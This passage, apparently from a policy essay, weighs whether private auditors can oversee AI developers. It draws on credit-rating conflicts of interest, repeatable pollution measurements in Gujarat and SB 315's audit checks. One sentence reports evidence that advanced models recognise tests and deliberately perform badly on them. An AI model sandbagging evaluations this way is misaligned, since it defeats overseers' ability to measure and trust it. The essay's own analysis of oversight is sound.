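The best-known warning comes from credit rating agencies, which bond issuers usually choose and pay. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when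 the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

The small number of AI developers would make this worse. If six of them shared five private regulators, most regulators would depend on a single client for their fees. The government could threaten to withdraw a lenient regulator's licence, but it might hesitate if that left a leading developer with no regulator. This kind of market seems more promising for the thousands of businesses that use AI in hiring or lending, where regulators would depend less on any one client and the government could measure the results.

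### What a second reading can settle

The Gujarat trial worked partly because other people could repeat the auditors' measurements. Two engineers with the same equipment could test the same chimney a week apart and expect roughly similar results. If an auditor reported 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre, just under the legal limit of 150, and a second engineer measured 400, the board had good reason to suspect the auditor.

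Many of the most important AI risks have no such limit or measurement. Experts do not agree on how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or on how to show that a model will behave well when nobody is watching. Mehta cites evidence that advanced models can recognise tests and deliberately perform badly on them. Two honest evaluators can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. A bonus for matching the second evaluator, meant to reward accuracy, might then teach the first to guess what colleagues will say.

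Waiting for results would not solve the problem. Suppose a safe developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and lenient oversight lets that risk rise to 1%. If six developers each carried the higher risk, a government would wait about 17 years on average for the first catastrophe to reveal the mistake.

Auditors can still repeat some of the work. A second team can attack the same simulated network, check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, or compare an incident log with what the company told the state. Most of the checks SB 315 requires are of this kind, so random assignment and repeat checks should suit it fairly well. But under such a law, a developer with a weak safety framework could pass an honest audit every year.
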